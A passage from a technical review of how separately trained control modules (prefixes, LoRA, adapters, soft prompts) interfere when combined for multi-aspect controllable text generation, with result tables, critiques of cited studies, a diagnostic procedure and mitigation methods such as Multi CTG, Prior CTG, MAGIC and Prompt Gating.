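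In logarithms, the method adds the modules' weighted scores to the frozen model's own. The weights have a fixed sum, so each new condition weakens the others, much as it does when LoRA outputs are averaged.

They tested blends of two news topics on a version of GPT-2 trained on short everyday stories. Perplexity rose slowly up to twice GeDi's usual strength and faster beyond that. To test control, they shifted the weight from one topic to the other in five steps and checked whether a classifier ranked the resulting sentences in the same order. The rankings agreed significantly more often than chance, and agreement improved as the total strength increased. In one example, a blend of 25% sports and 75% business produced a sentence about a company that owned a team and had to pay a fine.

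Equal weights did not guarantee an equal mixture. With sports and business weighted at 50% each, the system wrote "The players were joined by a few of them", which the classifier rated as 84% sports. Lin and Riedl also measured only the order of the sentences, so their results can't be used to calculate how many covered both topics.

### Several modules for the same aspect

Lorandi and Belz combined up to five of the QLoRA modules described earlier on the same three frozen models, without further training. Three of the modules were for sentiment (Yelp, IMDb and SST-2) and two were for topic (AG News and DBpedia).

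Attaching all three sentiment modules tests whether modules that learned the same task from different data work better together. It does not raise N, because the text still has to meet only one condition. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on openings from the three sentiment datasets.

| Frozen model | Best single module | Three summed | Three outputs averaged | One module trained on all three datasets |
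|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 86.3 |

The sum of the three modules matched or beat the best single module on every frozen model. It also beat a module trained jointly on the same data, though the sum had three times as many weights. When Lorandi and Belz compared the sum with the module trained on each test's own dataset, the sum did better in seven of nine cases and averaged 93.3% against 91.4%. Sums of two modules averaged only 90.8%, so adding modules did not steadily improve results.

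Lorandi and Belz attribute the gain to generalisation across datasets, but the greater strength of the combined modules could also explain it. Adding three modules that learned similar updates is something like running one module at triple strength. Averaging the modules uses the same three datasets without this increase in strength, and it scored below the best single module with both Llama models. Running a single module at two or three times its normal scale would help separate the two explanations, but the study does not include this test.

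The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar openings, where the sum tied with the Yelp module on Llama 3 8B and was about 2 points behind it on the other two models.

Combining the two topic modules did not help either. Their sum scored 82.6% to 85.3% on openings from the topic datasets, about 3 points below the AG News module alone, because the DBpedia module was weaker. When a general-purpose language model judged the texts, the loss was 1.5 points or less for the Llama models but almost 5 for Mistral. A developer with one good module should therefore test a second one before adding it.

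The study's scores for weight averaging need particular caution. With all three frozen models, the average of the IMDb and SST-2 modules has exactly the same scores as the average of the Yelp and SST-2 modules on five of the six sentiment tests. In the tests that combined sentiment with topic, the averaged pair's sentiment scores on both sets of image captions are identical to those of the topic module alone, again with all three models. An error in the software or the tables is more likely than so many coincidences. The algebra still gives good reason to avoid averaging the matrices separately, but these scores don't show how much doing so reduces accuracy.

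### Modules for different aspects

Requests for both a sentiment and a topic are the best test of a higher N. For these, Lorandi and Belz combined either two modules (one trained on all the sentiment data, the other on all the topic data) or the five modules trained on single datasets. They used the short PPLM prompts and the image captions, in full and shortened, with all eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics, which gave 1,880 texts per run.

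The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, in percent. The first two columns of scores come from requests for one aspect at a time, averaged over the three sets of openings. Chance is 50% for sentiment, 25% for topic and 12.5% for joint success.

| Modules attached | Sentiment alone | Topic alone | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.41 | 37.47 | 19.95 |
| Sentiment module | 77.86 | 38.90 | 26.44 |
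| Topic module | 51.76 | 55.01 | 23.95 |
| Both, summed | 70.09 | 47.63 | 26.76 |
| Both, averaged | 65.79 | 44.04 | 25.89 |
| Five modules, summed | 72.83 | 29.45 | 20.78 |
| Five modules, averaged | 63.08 | 37.44 | 23.17 |

Joint success was low throughout. Summing the two modules raised it by about 7 points over the untuned model, but the sentiment module alone raised it almost as much. Strong control of one aspect with almost none of the other produced about as many fully correct texts as moderate control of both. On Llama 3 8B, the sum (23.85%) was below the sentiment module alone (25.66%), and on Mistral 7B, the sum (25.53%) was slightly below the topic module alone (26.06%).

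Using all five modules was worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, summing their outputs kept much of the sentiment control but pushed topic accuracy 8 points below that of the untuned model, close to chance. The three sentiment modules at full strength may have outweighed the two topic modules. But the effect depended on the frozen model. Topic accuracy stayed near the untuned level with Llama 3 8B and above it with Mistral 7B. Averaging the five outputs avoided the drop on Llama 3.1 8B but left topic control at the untuned level.

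The table below compares joint success with the products of the separate accuracies to check for interference. The products come from the published scores for each set of openings, weighted by the size of the set.

| Frozen model | Expected from each module on its own | Expected from the summed pair's scores on single requests | Measured joint success of the summed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 31.2 | 23.9 |
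| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0 | 29.2 | 25.5 |

These products assume that failures on sentiment and topic are independent. The assumption seems acceptable here, because the same calculation for the untuned models gives 18.8% to 19.2%, close to the measured 19.2% to 20.4%.

The summed pair therefore falls 10 to 16 points short of what its modules could achieve without interference. Attaching the other module accounts for 6 to 9 of those points, even when the user requests only one aspect. The remaining 4 to 7 points are lost only when the text must meet both conditions. Each module had trained on openings with a single label, so a request with two labels was also new to it.

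Results for the summed pair varied widely between training runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation over three runs reached 20 points for sentiment and 15 for topic. Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain this. Lorandi and Belz chose the best rate for each module separately. In one run, the sentiment module's rate was 40 times the topic module's, and in another it was the reverse. A higher rate usually produces a larger weight update, which then dominates the sum. On Llama 3 8B, where every one of these modules used the low rate, the standard deviation never exceeded 7 points. Settings that make each module most accurate on its own can therefore unbalance the pair.

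The study has no module trained on texts labelled for both aspects, so it doesn't show how much joint training would have helped. It also doesn't test beyond N = 2, even with five modules attached.

### What a scaling law for merging predicts

The largest study of how results change with the number of merged models measures prediction loss instead of control. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained specialist versions of the same base model in nine subjects, including algebra, biology and computer code. They repeated this for base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and measured the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of 10,866 merged models on unseen text.

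For a base model of a given size, the expected loss after merging k specialists closely followed

L(k) = L_∞ + A / (k + b)

L_∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. The gap between the loss and L_∞ shrinks roughly as 1/k, so the gain from each additional model shrinks roughly as 1/k². With b = 0, the second model lowers the loss by A/2, the third by A/6 and the ninth by A/72. Wang and colleagues found that five models typically provided 85% of the improvement from nine, and six provided 90%. For the 32-billion-weight model, the average loss within single subjects fell from 0.493 with one specialist to 0.430 with nine.

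The 1/k pattern comes from averaging. Each specialist's weight update has a part shared by all the specialists and a part of its own. Averaging k updates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual parts by k. Near the average update, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the expected excess loss is also proportional to 1/k. This derivation requires equal weights with a fixed total, so it doesn't cover summing modules at full strength, where the total grows with every module.

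Even for averaged modules, the law doesn't predict control accuracy. Averaging removes what is particular to each specialist, which may be what the user wants from a control module. If one module makes text positive and another makes it about sports, the common part of their updates may have neither effect.

Prediction loss can also hide a failure of control, because it weights every token equally. In a restaurant review, most words would be equally likely under a positive or a negative label, and a few words such as "delicious" or "cold" decide the sentiment. A merged model could predict the ordinary words slightly better and still produce the wrong sentiment.

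Wang and colleagues don't claim that task scores follow their law, and their own tests show that scores can diverge far from it. They merged five specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B, for skills including mathematics, safety and instruction following. Mean accuracy over all the benchmarks rose from 0.411 for single specialists to 0.469 for all five merged. But on the instruction-following benchmark, which is the closest to controlled generation, the best specialist scored 0.545 and the five-model merge scored 0.251, the same as the average of the five specialists.

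## Why combined modules interfere, and how to tell

Each module is trained as the only one attached to the frozen model, so adding a second puts both in conditions they weren't trained for. Prefixes then have to share attention, while the outputs of LoRA modules and adapters can add up to too large a change. Later layers can make either problem worse. Control can also fail without interference, either because the requested labels rarely occur together or because one of the modules never worked properly.

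### Prefixes compete for attention

Suppose that the attention weights at some position, before the model scales them to add up to 1, come to 6 for the text, 4 for prefix 1 and 10 for prefix 2. The shares of attention are then:

| Attached | Text | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 only | 60% | 40% | n/a |
| Prefix 2 only | 37.5% | n/a | 62.5% |
| Both | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Prefix 1 loses half of its share when prefix 2 is added, while prefix 2 loses only a fifth. If prefix 1 controls sentiment and prefix 2 controls topic, the output may stay on topic but lose the requested tone. The text's share also falls, so the model relies less on what it has already written.

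Raising prefix 1's number from 4 to about 10.7 would restore its 40% share, but prefix 2 would drop to 37.5% and the text to 22.5%. No weighting can give both prefixes the shares they had alone, because those shares, 40% and 62.5%, add up to more than 100%. In a real model, the numbers differ at every position and layer, so a prefix may lose control over some words and not others.

### Added updates can overshoot

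Summed LoRA modules don't have to share a fixed total. Each adds its full output, and the size of the sum depends on how far the outputs point in the same direction. If N outputs each have size a, and every pair has cosine similarity c, the sum has size

a × √(N + N(N − 1)c)

The similarity c is 1 for outputs in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal outputs (those at right angles). Four orthogonal outputs of equal size add up to twice the size of one, because √4 = 2. Four aligned outputs add up to four times the size of one, and four outputs with c = 0.2 add up to about 2.5 times. Outputs in opposite directions partly or completely cancel.

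*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the plain sum of N modules as an N-fold over-perturbation and considers dividing it by √N. The N-fold figure applies when the modules are aligned. Dividing by √N restores the original size only when they are orthogonal, and with four modules, it still halves the strength of each.

Making modules' outputs orthogonal, so that none adds to or subtracts from another's direction, did not improve results in one test of combined modules. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used 30 LoRA modules for an image generator, each trained on one subject. They combined every pair, using random masks so that the two modules never changed the same number in a layer's output. People preferred images from the plain, unmasked sum in 81.3% of comparisons.

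Masking also lowered image quality, so a fairer comparison is with random masks that allowed overlap. People preferred the orthogonal version in 52.7% of those comparisons, close to an even split. Removing the overlap within each layer therefore did little to help the image generator show both subjects. Later layers process the combined result, so orthogonal changes can still affect the same feature of the output.

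### Small differences reach later layers

Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, 2025) measured how much merging image classifiers shifts the distribution of hidden states that each layer receives. The shift grew sharply with depth and was larger in the bigger of their two models.

Their measure was an absolute distance, which can grow simply because the hidden states get larger. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) used relative error, which accounts for this. In an image model merged from 20 specialists, errors still compounded, but the relative error peaked at only about 1.7 to 2.1 times its starting value, depending on the merging method.

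Each image in these tests belonged to a single task, so that task's specialist provided the correct hidden states for comparison. *FeatCal* (2026) likewise defines drift as the difference at each layer between the merged model and the specialist on the same input. A positive sports story has no such specialist when the sentiment and topic modules are trained separately, because neither module alone shows what the hidden states should be.

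### Measuring interference against joint training

Huang and colleagues used jointly trained modules as the reference. For two modules, they defined mutual interference (MI) as

MI ≈ ‖H(x, φ̂₁, φ̂₂) − H(x, φ̃₁, φ̃₂)‖

Here H is the hidden state that a layer produces from input x, and the double bars give the length of the difference. The modules φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ were trained separately on texts with one label each, while φ̃₁ and φ̃₂ were trained together on texts with both labels. Modules trained together should already work well together, so the distance from them shows how much worse separately trained modules work together.

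Huang and colleagues averaged this distance over restaurant reviews and plotted it for 12 layers of BART-large. For prefixes, the distance grew with depth. The distance at the last layer was consistent with the loss of accuracy across the methods they tried. But the plot covers only three methods, including their own gated module, so it is weak evidence that the distance predicts accuracy in general.

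The measurement also lacks a baseline for random variation. Two jointly trained pairs that start from different random numbers will usually produce different hidden states, even if they control the text equally well. The distance between those hidden states would show how much of the measured gap comes from interference. Like Buzzega and colleagues' measure, this one is absolute, so some of the growth may come from larger hidden states.

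### What the lower bound proves

Huang and colleagues also derived a minimum for the interference between two prefixes. Take one attention head, which is one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer. Let h̄ be its output from the text alone, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be what it would output from each prefix alone. With one prefix attached, and then with both, the head outputs

h₁ = s₁h̄ + t₁Δ₁

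h₁₂ = γh̄ + αΔ₁ + βΔ₂

The coefficients are shares of attention. In the earlier example, t₁ = 0.4 falls to α = 0.2, and t₂ = 0.625 falls to β = 0.5. The bound is

MI > (t₁ − α)‖Δ₁‖ + (t₂ − β)‖Δ₂‖

so it multiplies the size of each prefix's output by the share of attention that the prefix lost. If both outputs have length 1, the interference must exceed 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325.

This result depends on an assumption about the jointly trained pair. Huang and colleagues assume that this pair moves the output further from h̄ than the two separately trained prefixes do in total when each works alone:

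‖h̃₁₂ − h̄‖ > ‖ĥ₁ − h̄‖ + ‖ĥ₂ − h̄‖

They reason that two interacting modules should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but they neither derive nor test this.

The assumption rules out zero interference. When the separately trained prefixes are used together, each gets a smaller share of attention than it had alone, so together they move the output by less than the total on the right-hand side. Under the assumption, the jointly trained pair moves it by more than that total, so the two pairs cannot produce the same output.

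Joint training could just as well produce a smaller change. For example, two prefixes trained separately on restaurant reviews may both push the model towards the style of a review, whereas a jointly trained pair needs to do this only once. The assumption could then fail, and the bound would not apply.

The published algebra also has a gap: it replaces h̄ with γh̄ in the assumption without showing that the inequality still holds. A similar bound follows if ‖Δ₁ − h̄‖ and ‖Δ₂ − h̄‖ replace ‖Δ₁‖ and ‖Δ₂‖. Even then, the result covers only one layer, so it does not prove that interference grows with depth. It also concerns hidden states, and two different hidden states can lead to equally positive reviews.

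Huang and colleagues used the bound to motivate gates that limit the size of each module's effect. Smaller effects lower the guaranteed minimum interference, but the actual interference may not fall, so experiments are needed to tell whether the gates work.

### Losses in restaurant reviews

The accuracy tests give more direct evidence of interference. Huang and colleagues combined two sentiments with three cuisines and generated 375 reviews for each of the six combinations. The table shows their baseline systems' accuracy, in percent, on one condition at a time and on two together. Tailor is a soft-prompt system that also adjusts how the prompts attend to each other. Dist. Lens is Huang and colleagues' name for Multi CTG, the only system here that trains its parts jointly rather than separately.

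| System | Sentiment, alone | Sentiment, together | Cuisine, alone | Cuisine, together | Perplexity, alone | Perplexity, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 51.4 | 364 | 617 |
| Dist. Lens | 94.6 | 77.5 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 33 | 53 |
| Soft prompts | 54.1 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 48 | 41 |
| Prefixes | 84.8 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 69.1 | 22 | 147 |
| Tailor | 88.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 68.7 | 32 | 40 |

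Prefixes lost 37 points on sentiment when combined, which left them with no control over it. The classifier judged 61% of their texts positive when the request was for positive reviews, and about 66% positive when it was for negative ones. The negative prefix had reached 98.9% accuracy alone.

Their smaller loss on cuisine may understate the damage. The printed samples include fragments such as "is about Mexican food", which echo the request. A classifier could easily classify such text as being about Mexican food, even though it is not a usable review.

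GeDi had the opposite problem, keeping its sentiment score but losing 46 points on cuisine. Accuracy stayed at 93% for American food but fell to 36% for Asian and 25% for Mexican. GeDi's high sentiment score is also doubtful, since human raters gave its texts only 1.67 out of 5 for sentiment.

One combination, positive reviews of American food, scored 1,835 and raised GeDi's average perplexity to 617. The other five combinations averaged 373, close to the 364 for single conditions, so GeDi's text was already poor before Huang and colleagues combined the guide models.

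Soft prompts lost little control when combined because they had little to begin with. Their sentiment accuracy alone was only 54%, where chance is 50%. A small drop therefore doesn't show that modules combine well unless they also work well alone.

Huang and colleagues then added tense and required keywords to the same test. The results show how well separately trained prefixes control the original conditions as more are added.

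| Active conditions (N) | Sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Tense (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8 | 78.5 | n/a | 22 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 69.1 | n/a | 147 |
| 3 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 24.5 | 155 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 18.8 | 160 |

Sentiment control disappeared when the second prefix was added. Cuisine control weakened more gradually and fell to chance, about 33%, with the fourth. The score for required keywords is uncertain because the published figure, 29.55%, is exactly the mean of the other three scores, while the averages column shows 15.47. The two numbers were probably swapped.

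### Losses in translation

Huang and colleagues ran a second test on German-to-English translation with mBART, a multilingual relative of BART. One module made the translation include required English words, another controlled tense, and a third used a French version of the sentence as extra context. The captions describe the test as two-aspect, but the printed examples have all three conditions, so N may be 3.

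| Module | Required words, alone (%) | Required words, together (%) | Tense, alone (%) | Tense, together (%) | BLEU, alone | BLEU, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 85.3 | 7.5 | 83.3 | 43.5 | 36.7 | 0.4 |
| Parallel adapters | 91.8 | 48.4 | 83.6 | 67.9 | 37.3 | 21.8 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 50.8 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 36.2 | 25.0 |
| Soft prompts | 74.9 | 64.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 35.4 | 34.2 |

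Without any module, the model included 51.0% of the required words, got the tense right 79.5% of the time and scored 32.7 BLEU. The combined LoRA modules therefore did no better than the model alone on required words, and did worse on tense and translation quality. They lost 37 points on required words and 10 on tense. Parallel adapters, which run alongside the model's own layers, lost 43 and 16 points respectively.

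Soft prompts lost 10 points on required words and 0.1 on tense. Unlike in the review test, they had a real effect to begin with, and kept more than half of their gain on required words. Tense is a less sensitive test because no module raised it by more than 5 points in the first place.

Copying may explain some of the mistakes, in addition to attention shares and the size of updates. A module that has learned to copy required words from its input may also copy words from the tense instruction, which was absent during its training. With LoRA, one translation requested in the future tense ended in "train with the future". With adapters, another began "This tense and another room".

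### Why LoRA fared better in the 2026 tests

Lorandi and Belz found much less interference when they summed a sentiment module and a topic module. On Llama 3.1 8B, each module kept about 60% of the accuracy gain it produced on its own, whereas Huang and colleagues' LoRA module for required words kept none of its gain.

The task is a likely reason, given the copying mistakes. A review can still be positive if some of its wording changes, but a translation must contain the exact words requested and keep the meaning of the source. Huang and colleagues may also have had three modules active instead of two.

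Model size could matter too. The frozen mBART model has 24 layers of width 1,024, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096. A larger model may accommodate several changes better, although Buzzega and colleagues found a greater mismatch in their larger image model.

The combination rules are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues say only that they concatenated the modules, which for LoRA normally means summing their full updates. Lorandi and Belz also summed the updates, after multiplying each module's output by 16/64. They used the same factor in training, so we can't tell from it whether their updates were larger or smaller than those of Huang and colleagues.

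Training also differed. Huang and colleagues list 150,000 training steps on 4.5 million sentence pairs for translation, while the 2026 modules made at most three passes through much smaller datasets. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) links overtraining to poor merging, and cites earlier findings that LoRA models are harder to merge than fully fine-tuned ones. Running the translation modules in pairs and at reduced strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

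*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports a more favourable result for larger numbers of modules, finding that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. Its method selects 20 LoRA modules for each input and weights their outputs by relevance. However, modules unrelated to the input get weights near zero, so the output may have depended mainly on far fewer than 20. The benchmarks also tested one task at a time, which is easier than meeting 20 conditions in one text.

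### Some labels rarely occur together

The same module can combine well with one label and badly with another. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* reports how often texts were about business when the request also specified a sentiment:

| System | Business only (%) | With negative (%) | With positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 75.7 | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 93.5 | 79.2 | 41.7 |

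GeDi's score did not drop when a business story also had to be negative, but it fell 21 points when the story had to be positive. A module that imitates typical business news also picks up its negative slant. A general clash between topic and sentiment modules would not produce this difference.

The paper explains this by treating the texts with each label as a cloud of points. A separately trained module pushes the model towards the centre of its own cloud, and two modules together push it somewhere between the two centres. If the clouds are lopsided, the few texts with both labels may lie elsewhere. For example, if the centres are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) but the clouds overlap only near (5, 8), averaging the centres gives (5, 0), which misses the overlap however well each module works alone.

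### When a defective module looks like interference

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, examined LoRA modules from a public online collection. To measure the effect on a model's existing skills, they added four modules, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at full strength. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, a loss of 10.5 points before rounding.

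The loss rose to 21.7 points when the set included a defective module. But this comparison also changed other modules in the set, and the figures came from different runs. A later series of tests gives a clearer picture:

| Modules added | Loss on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|
| Four sound modules | 9.2 |
| The same four and a module with almost no effect | 9.6 |
| The same four and a module made for Llama 3 | 32.7 |
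| Two of the four and both defective modules | 21.7 |

The module made for Llama 3 caused almost all of the extra damage. Its download page listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file named the older model. Aharon and colleagues blame the version mismatch, though the size of the module's total weight change could also explain the damage. That change measured about 46, compared with 16.6 for the mathematics module and less than 2 for each of the other three. Testing the module on Llama 3, or at lower strength on Llama 3.1, would help show which explanation is right.

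Even the loss from merging the four sound modules may include little interference. Used alone, the mathematics module lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points, the general module by 5.3 and the code module by 2.2, while the medical module raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, about the same as the merged model's loss. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a few points of interference could still exist.

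The effects of separate modules can also partly offset each other. On Mistral 7B, a mathematics module raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points and a general module lowered it by 13.3. Adding both lowered it by only 5.1 points, about half the 10.4-point loss expected from summing their separate effects.

Halving the strength of the four Llama modules restored the GSM8K score to 70.5%, but this does not show that the weakened modules still had their intended effects. Even at full strength, none had raised the score on its own target test by more than 2.6 points, so there was little benefit to preserve. For control modules, a test at reduced strength has to measure control as well as text quality.

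Aharon and colleagues recommend checking that a module lists exactly the right base model and that the overall size of its weight changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 1. Only 6 of 80 modules in a sample of search results passed both checks, although many of the rejected ones may work well on the models they were made for. The threshold of 1 suited this study, but another model or set of trained layers may need a different one.

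### How to find the cause

The procedure below starts with the cheapest explanations. All the tests should use the same openings, judges and generation settings.

1. Check that every module names the exact version of the frozen model, and measure the size of its weight change if it is a LoRA module. Then test the frozen model without any module.
2. Test each module alone on its own condition. If it does no better than the frozen model, replace or retrain it. A brief look at its output is not enough: on ten short prompts, the module made for Llama 3 seemed no more unusual than the sound ones.
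3. Attach the modules in pairs. Request one condition at a time, then both. If accuracy falls when only one condition is requested, the other module's presence is causing the loss. A further drop when both are requested may come from the unfamiliar request or from conflicting labels.
4. Compare results for individual label combinations. If positive business stories fail but negative ones succeed, look for real examples of positive business news in the training data. If there are few, more data for that combination may help more than a new merging rule. Losses across all combinations suggest a problem with the modules.
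5. Vary the strength of each module. If one module at double strength fails in the same way as the pair, the total change is probably too large. If weakening one module restores the other's control, the pair is unbalanced. For a prefix, adding ln(c) to its attention scores before they become shares multiplies its weight by c.
6. Attach all the modules, then remove each one in turn. If every pair works but the full set fails, the total change may be too large. Removing one module at a time also shows which one costs the others the most control.

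Testing all 35 possible requests in the restaurant example with 400 texts each takes 14,000 texts, and testing different strengths takes more. With accuracy near 80%, a difference of less than about 5 or 6 points between two sets of 400 texts could be due to chance. Repeating the most important comparisons with modules from another training run is also worthwhile, because the balance within a pair can change between runs.

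## Reducing interference

Joint training reduces interference most thoroughly, but it also requires the most data and retraining. Developers who prefer to train modules separately can limit how strongly each one acts, apply it only to certain words, or leave out modules that the text doesn't need. In the restaurant-review tests, separately trained modules with gates beat a jointly trained system.

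### A shared space for all the conditions

Multi CTG, the system from *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, is trained on single-label collections: 10,000 film reviews labelled for sentiment, 10,000 news texts labelled for topic, and 10,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called a point, and a small network turns the point into a prefix. The two are trained so that the prefix makes a frozen GPT-2 reproduce the original text.

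Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors:

L = w₁L_R + w₂L_C + w₃L_G

L_R is the error in rebuilding the texts. L_C is the error of classifiers that distinguish the labels within an aspect, such as positive from negative. L_G is the distance between the centres of the aspects' points. Film reviews and news differ in much more than their labels, so without L_G their points could occupy separate regions, with nothing close to both "positive" and "sports". Leaving out L_G lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 71.6% on sentiment and from 84.8% to 75.9% on topic.

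To write a positive sports story, the software searches for a place where the two regions meet:

1. It picks several starting points that are close to both positive and sports examples.
2. From each one, it finds the K nearest positive examples and the K nearest sports examples, and averages each group. (K here is a search setting, not the number of stored conditions.)
3. It moves to the midpoint of the two averages and repeats step 2.
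4. It turns the best final point into a prefix.

In the earlier example, the two clouds overlapped only near (5, 8), and averaging their centres gave (5, 0). Suppose the search starts at (5, 6), and the nearest examples average (4.5, 7.5) for one label and (5.5, 7.9) for the other. The next point is the midpoint of those averages, (5, 7.7), which is close to the overlap.

If K is large enough to include every example, step 2 returns the two centres and the search becomes plain averaging. Varying K therefore shows how much the search contributes. All scores are percentages, and the average includes non-toxicity.

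| Examples per label (K) | Sentiment | Topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (plain averaging) | 70.5 | 67.9 | 75.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| 300 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| 200 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| 150 | 79.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 80.8 |
| 1 | 63.1 | 80.9 | 78.8 |

Searching clearly beat plain averaging, and even the settings next to the best one scored 8 to 10 points higher than averaging did. The headline score of 87.4% is probably a little high, though, because it is the best of 18 settings and sentiment accuracy dropped by 7.5 points when K went from 200 to 150.

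The search helped most with positive business news, where 91.7% of the texts were about business, compared with 41.7% for Contrastive Prefix. Since 87.6% of all the texts were positive, between 79% and 88% met both conditions. For positive world news, the search kept to the topic less often than Contrastive Prefix, with 58.0% of the texts about world affairs compared with 64.8%.

### Reshaping the clouds so that averaging works

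Prior CTG, from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), starts from Multi CTG's points and changes the shape of the clouds. A reversible network F moves each point x to a new position z = F(x). Training makes the points for each label a form a simple bell-shaped cloud with centre μₐ and widths σₐ:

ln p(x | a) = ln Normal(F(x); μₐ, σₐ²) + ln |det dF/dx|

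The last term accounts for how much F stretches or squeezes the space around x. To combine conditions, the software takes a weighted average of their centres, adds random variation, and runs F backwards to get a point it can turn into a prefix.

Averaging makes more sense for these simple clouds. If two clouds are round and equally wide, no point is a better compromise between them than the midpoint of their centres. The midpoint may still be a poor choice if the clouds are far apart. Each cloud's density at the midpoint is 61% of its peak when the centres are 2σ apart, but about 1% when they are 6σ apart.

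The paper's mathematical guarantees add little. One is that a point with non-zero density for a label still has non-zero density after F runs backwards, but a bell curve is above zero everywhere, so this is true of every point. Another is that a point with equal density under two labels still has equal density under both afterwards, but such a point can be very unlikely under both. The midpoint also may not be the best choice if the clouds are wider in some directions than in others.

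The experimental results are more persuasive. The table compares percentage accuracy on single conditions with accuracy when sentiment, topic and non-toxicity are all active.

| System | Sentiment, alone | Sentiment, combined | Topic, alone | Topic, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Prefix, concatenated | 89.5 | 67.3 | 86.7 | 71.8 |
| Multi CTG | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| Prior CTG | 97.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 89.3 |

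Concatenated prefixes lost 22 points on sentiment and 15 on topic when the conditions were combined. Multi CTG lost about 6 on each, which is good evidence that a shared space reduces interference. Prior CTG lost 5 and 7, about the same on average, so its advantage over Multi CTG came from better control of each condition alone.

These scores may also be hard to reproduce. In the 2026 re-evaluation by Lorandi and Belz, Prior CTG scored only 64.9% on topic control when it also had to control sentiment.

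### Making up for rare combinations

A shared space can still reproduce the imbalances in its training data. If most business news is negative, the search has few positive examples to find. Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with MAGIC, a system that creates artificial points for the rare combinations.

They first used a classifier to add sentiment labels to news that had only topic labels. MAGIC then splits the point for each story into two parts:

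Z = h_topic + h_sentiment

Adding the topic part of a negative business story to the sentiment part of a positive sports story gives a point for positive business news. Liu and colleagues call such points counterfactual because they represent how a story would look with a different sentiment.

This works only if the sentiment part contains no information about the topic. MAGIC is therefore trained to rebuild each story using the sentiment part of another story with the same sentiment but a different topic. Another penalty keeps each artificial point close to the average of real stories with the same pair of labels.

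The separation was good but incomplete. Of the world-news texts, 90.7% were on topic with their own sentiment parts, but only 74.9% were with sentiment parts from business stories. For the other three topics, no such swap lowered the on-topic share by more than 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues tested the systems on news with seven negative stories for every three positive ones in each topic, and on the more balanced data from the original Multi CTG study. The scores are percentages.

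| System | Sentiment, balanced | Sentiment, 7:3 | Topic, balanced | Topic, 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi CTG | 86.7 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 65.5 |
| Prior CTG | 92.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 78.4 |
| MAGIC | 94.2 | 94.5 | 89.4 | 88.5 |

The imbalance lowered topic scores by 19 points for Multi CTG and 11 for Prior CTG, but by only 1 for MAGIC. On balanced data, MAGIC was barely ahead of Prior CTG, so it mainly corrects for uneven data rather than fixing interference in general. MAGIC's text was also less predictable, with a perplexity of 43 on the imbalanced data, compared with 34 for Prior CTG.

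Most of MAGIC's benefit came from adding artificial points when generating text. Without them during generation, its average over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity fell from 92.6% to 86.9%, about the same as Prior CTG's 86.2%. Leaving them out of training lowered the average only to 90.5%. A developer who already has a shared space might get much of the gain by improving the search, although creating the points still requires a network trained to separate topic from sentiment.

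### Gates for separately trained modules

Huang and colleagues wanted to reduce interference without giving up separate training. Their method, Prompt Gating, gives each condition a written description, such as "This is a positive review", and 100 trained vectors that follow the text in the input. In each encoder layer of BART, the module also changes the output of the attention part, but only at its own 100 positions:

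new state = σ(G) ⊙ (A + P)

A is the attention output at those positions, and P is a set of trained numbers that the module adds to it. The gate σ(G) is another set of trained numbers, all between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of A + P by its own gate. A gate of 0.1 keeps a tenth of the entry's value. The module affects the text's positions only indirectly, when they attend to the module's positions in the next layer.

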